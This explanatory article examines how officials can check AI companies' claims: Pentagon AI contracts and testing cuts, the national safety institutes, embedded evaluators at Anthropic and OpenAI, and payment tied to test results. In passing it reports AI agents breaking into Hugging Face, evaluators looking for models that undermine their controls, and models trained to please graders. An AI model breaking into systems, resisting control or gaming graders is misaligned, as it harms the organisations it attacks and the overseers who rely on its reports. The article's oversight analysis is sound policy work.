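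This is a reasonable answer for a prototype, because a system is hard to test for a job before anyone has adapted it to that job. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts need no earlier assessment, but pointed out that the Pentagon had described these contracts as a way to address critical national security problems. Prototypes can also enter real use very quickly. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude, through a Palantir targeting platform, to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. That was less than a year after the awards, though the platform may not have been part of them.

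Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights. With the weights, the government could keep a fixed copy, run it on its own computers and look inside it for faults. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share them. A buyer without weights can still learn a lot from a model's answers, but the company might change the model after the test. Khlaaf gave the example of Grok, which praised Hitler in July 2025 after xAI changed its instructions.

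According to Toh and Ayoub, Pete Hegseth also halved the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees the testing of major weapons and ended all its contractor support, although the office was responsible for 268 systems. The cuts matter more for AI inside weapons than for a chatbot that drafts memos.

Toh and Ayoub also describe industry leaders urging the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software. Self-certification would leave the official in the worked example at about 27 percent, because a company that would exaggerate in a sales meeting might also exaggerate on a certification form. Toh and Ayoub raise a similar worry about Scale AI, which sells the Pentagon language models and has designed a framework for testing them.

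Tests in varied conditions have exposed weaknesses in older military systems. In near-perfect conditions, the Pentagon's Maven software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. An Air Force system detected only 25 percent of missile threats when testers gave it footage from an unfamiliar angle. These were image-recognition programs, so their results are weak evidence about today's frontier models. But a company demonstration in clear weather, from the usual angle, would have hidden both problems.

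A test also needs a definition of success. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials running the Army's augmented-reality headset program had not set basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset. Most soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment. The program had spent about $1.5 billion by 2023.

The Pentagon set itself a July 2026 deadline to demonstrate its priority AI projects, but Kane and Chaudhry say that it missed the deadline and has said nothing since about how the projects are going. That silence is a bad sign because the Pentagon could easily prove any progress, though secrecy could also explain it. They also criticise a presidential memorandum of 5 June that made reliable AI one of its four aims but named no office to check reliability and provided no money to do so.

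### What the national institutes can check

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart can test models before release if companies agree. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with both institutes and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. Early versions are useful because a tester who gets only the final model, days before release, has little time to find anything that might delay it.

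AISI's results for Mythos show how much a well-funded institute can learn about a specific ability. The American centre is in a weaker position. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the same Associated Press story, attributes this to two former officials. Critics feared the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped being closer to the president would bring the centre more money.

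No public evidence shows that the White House has altered a finding, but the possibility makes a favourable finding weaker evidence. If political pressure raised the chance that a bad system gets a favourable report from 10 to 30 percent, the ratio in the worked example would fall from 8 to about 2.7, and the official's confidence in the system would be 50 percent instead of 75.

The government has also kept its rules for testing secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret. A pass gives outsiders little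 evidence about a model if they don't know what the test required.

The centre has made some progress on the tests themselves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the centre developed with Scale AI to see how much models help people with work that could be useful or dangerous. (CAISSI is the centre's latest name.) About 30 frontier models took the test, with a typical accuracy of 50 percent and about 67 percent for the best models. The developers kept the questions private so that companies couldn't train on them. This protects the test from most companies, but Scale has interests of its own, since Meta bought nearly half of it in 2025.

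Testing finished models also misses some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors and uses its models internally. A tester who has only the finished model also can't check a company's claims about how much the model speeds up its internal research.

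### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can see much of what its employees see. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic has delivered most of what it promised, at least for one evaluator. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models.

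Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR, which has seen the redacted evidence, may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, and this helps an official judge whether Anthropic had a good reason to withhold it. The new terms look better than those for METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, under which Anthropic could remove any non-public information. However, Anthropic still regards information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, and claims about faster research depend heavily on both.

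Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes its findings. If SecureBio publishes something favourable, an official should ask whether it also found anything it couldn't publish.

Accenture, a consulting company, has an obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough to meet that test, but it still profits when customers trust Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture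 plainly fails.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. OpenAI gives them some of its internal resources, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models, but it decides what each assessment needs. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

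Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms are restrictive, but readers will at least know where OpenAI got in the way.

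METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce will study OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down, which suggests that money is not Goodfire's only motive.

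OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak may have a grievance, but he had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knows what access they needed. Those investigators had only six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than people.

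Officials could have discounted Altman's promise too. He gave up nothing by making it, and he made it after his company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz sensibly welcomed the resulting assessments, which nobody had forced on OpenAI, but insisted that they don't meet the commitment.

The four assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and none is mainly about whether OpenAI exaggerates what its systems can do. If Apollo finds no sign that the models resist control, an official still learns nothing about whether OpenAI's "automated research intern" does the work the company says it does. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed is much closer to what the official needs, and OpenAI could invite a similar one.

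### Paying for tested performance

A buyer can also make the company bear part of the risk that its claim is false. Suppose the Pentagon offers $2 million for delivering a system and another $12 million if it passes a test on tasks the company has never seen. A company that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of passing expects $12.8 million. One that privately thinks its chance is 30 percent expects $5.6 million. If building the system costs $8 million, only the first company should accept.

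Under the 2025 awards, by contrast, the Pentagon pays for the services it orders, and the published descriptions don't tie payment to a test score. Paying by the order limits how much the Pentagon can waste on a bad product, but a company that oversells still gets paid for whatever officials order before they find out.

The money alone won't do much to keep the largest companies honest, because a defense contract is a tiny part of their revenue. They might accept a likely loss for the endorsement or for a chance at later sales. The test result would still be useful. To keep the test reliable, the Pentagon would have to write the tasks itself or hire someone who sells nothing to the bidders, and test again after each significant update. It would also need more testing staff, which is awkward after cutting them. Small companies might need a larger payment up front, since they can't afford to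 build a system for almost no pay.

Tying payment to tests works best for routine jobs with a clear result, such as sorting maintenance records or finding flaws in software. It is riskier for intelligence analysis, where a company might train its model to produce reports that graders like. The Pentagon cannot test a claim about 2028 today, but it could offer a larger payment for a system that passes a specified test by then, and very little for one that doesn't. If a company turned down generous terms, officials should give its forecast less weight, though it might have other reasons for refusing.
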